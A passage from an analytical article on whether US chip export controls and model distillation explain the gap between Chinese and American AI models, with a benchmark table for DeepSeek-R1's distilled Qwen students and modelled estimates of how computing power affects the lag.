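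Graylin adds that AI companies everywhere distil their own and each other's models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. So much published research makes it hard to believe that Chinese developers only copy, but it does not show how they trained any particular model.

Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement.

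Epoch AI's guess that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of computing power is more useful, though it rests on thin evidence. If that guess is right, distillation alone could explain why the lag is about seven months instead of 10 or 13. More efficient model designs could also explain it, but only if American developers had not adopted them too.

### What distillation cannot replace

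A student still needs a capable model to start from. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, it used Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pre-trained. Epoch AI gives their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of advanced science:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
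| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student almost matched its teacher on MATH, but scored 22 to 24 percentage points lower than its teacher on the other two tests. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much ability a small student can absorb. A developer that wants a student with the broad abilities of a frontier model will probably need a large student, and the chips to pre-train it.

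Distillation also replaces only part of reinforcement learning. To reason well in many situations, a model usually has to learn from its own attempts, which takes a lot of computing power and many practice tasks. The developer then needs more chips to serve the model to customers.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so poorly on cyberattacks. A developer can distil only what another model outputs, and the public versions of leading American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so they would provide few examples to copy. Distillation would not explain K3's low score in advanced mathematics, though, because American models don't restrict answers on that subject.

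American companies can also make their models harder to distill. The three agencies advised them to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. A company could keep its best model private or offer it only to selected customers. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

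### Do the controls bind, delay or backfire?

Liang was not arguing for the controls, but he gives some of the best evidence that they constrain Chinese companies. He told investors that China trailed the United States mainly in resources and almost not at all in people, and that even the difference in talent came from the difference in computing power. He was raising money to buy chips at the time, so he had reason to emphasise the shortage. Epoch AI also calls computing power the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and slow growth in Chinese chip production.

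Critics reply that the shortage has other causes. Chinese companies have less money, and Graylin notes that Beijing made them seek approval to buy Nvidia's H200s even after Washington allowed the sales. Both points are right, but neither explains the smuggling. A company that lacked only money would have no reason to buy smuggled chips if it could buy the same chips legally.

Others think the controls can delay Chinese developers but not stop them. Epoch AI leans toward this view for the longer run, because China is more likely to catch up in chipmaking as time passes. K3's results on the simulated cyberattack are consistent with that. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, after four closed models had succeeded. The two most reliable of those models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

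The value of such a delay depends on what the leading country does with it. Graylin notes that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, which is longer than most estimates of the Chinese lag. But AI companies increasingly use their models to speed up their own research. If this becomes a large advantage, a lead of a few months could grow.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that the controls backfire by speeding up Chinese chipmaking. Ngai and Leung quote him as saying in 2025 that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development". Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but Graylin, who does not sell chips, makes a similar argument. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* points to LongCat-2.0 as evidence, and suggests that controls meant to limit Chinese AI may end up supporting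 its development.

The same newsletter calls Meituan's model a proof of possibility, not of parity, and says that China cannot yet meet its need for high-bandwidth memory domestically. Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 purchases also weakens Huang's argument, because it suggests that the Chinese government would have supported domestic chips even if Washington had allowed more sales.

The controls could also speed up Chinese chipmaking and still leave China with less computing for years. Suppose they block 50 units of imported computing a year, and domestic output starts at 10 units and grows by 60% a year instead of 30%. The extra domestic output would not exceed the lost imports until the fifth year. It would take longer if imports would have grown without the controls.

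### How would Chinese models have done without the controls?

Export controls can have slowed Chinese developers even if the gap shrank. Suppose it fell from 14 months to seven. If it would have fallen to two without the controls, then the controls kept Chinese developers five months further behind, but if it would have fallen to seven anyway, they had no effect. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries cannot distinguish these cases because it starts in 2023, after the first controls.

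The best Chinese models are also a poor test of what Chinese companies can do without advanced chips, since the evidence suggests that DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's K3 were both trained on restricted Nvidia Blackwells. Their success may show that the controls have gaps, but it doesn't show that chips are unimportant. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is a better test, and outside benchmarks ranked it below the strongest American models. K3, released two weeks later, was considerably stronger, but the chips were not the only difference. Moonshot probably used about twice as much training compute, and it specialises in AI, while Meituan's main business is food delivery.

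Mistral, a French company, can buy Nvidia's best chips, but its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 139 for DeepSeek's R1, which was four months older. Access to chips is not enough by itself, and DeepSeek made better use of what it had. DeepSeek might still have gained a lot from more chips, since a developer that uses its chips well may gain more from extra ones than a less efficient developer would.

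China's smaller AI budgets make it harder to know how many more chips its developers would have bought without export controls. The 23-fold difference in private investment suggests that, even under free trade, they would have had less computing power than American companies. But investors may also have held back because Chinese companies could not buy the chips they wanted, in which case the controls also caused part of the investment gap.

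At the growth rates assumed earlier, five times as much computing would advance a developer by about seven months, which is as long as the average Chinese lag, and twice as much would advance it by about three months. Unrestricted access might therefore have brought Chinese developers level with the United States if they could have afforded five times as many chips, but if they could have afforded only twice as many, the controls would account for less than half of the lag.
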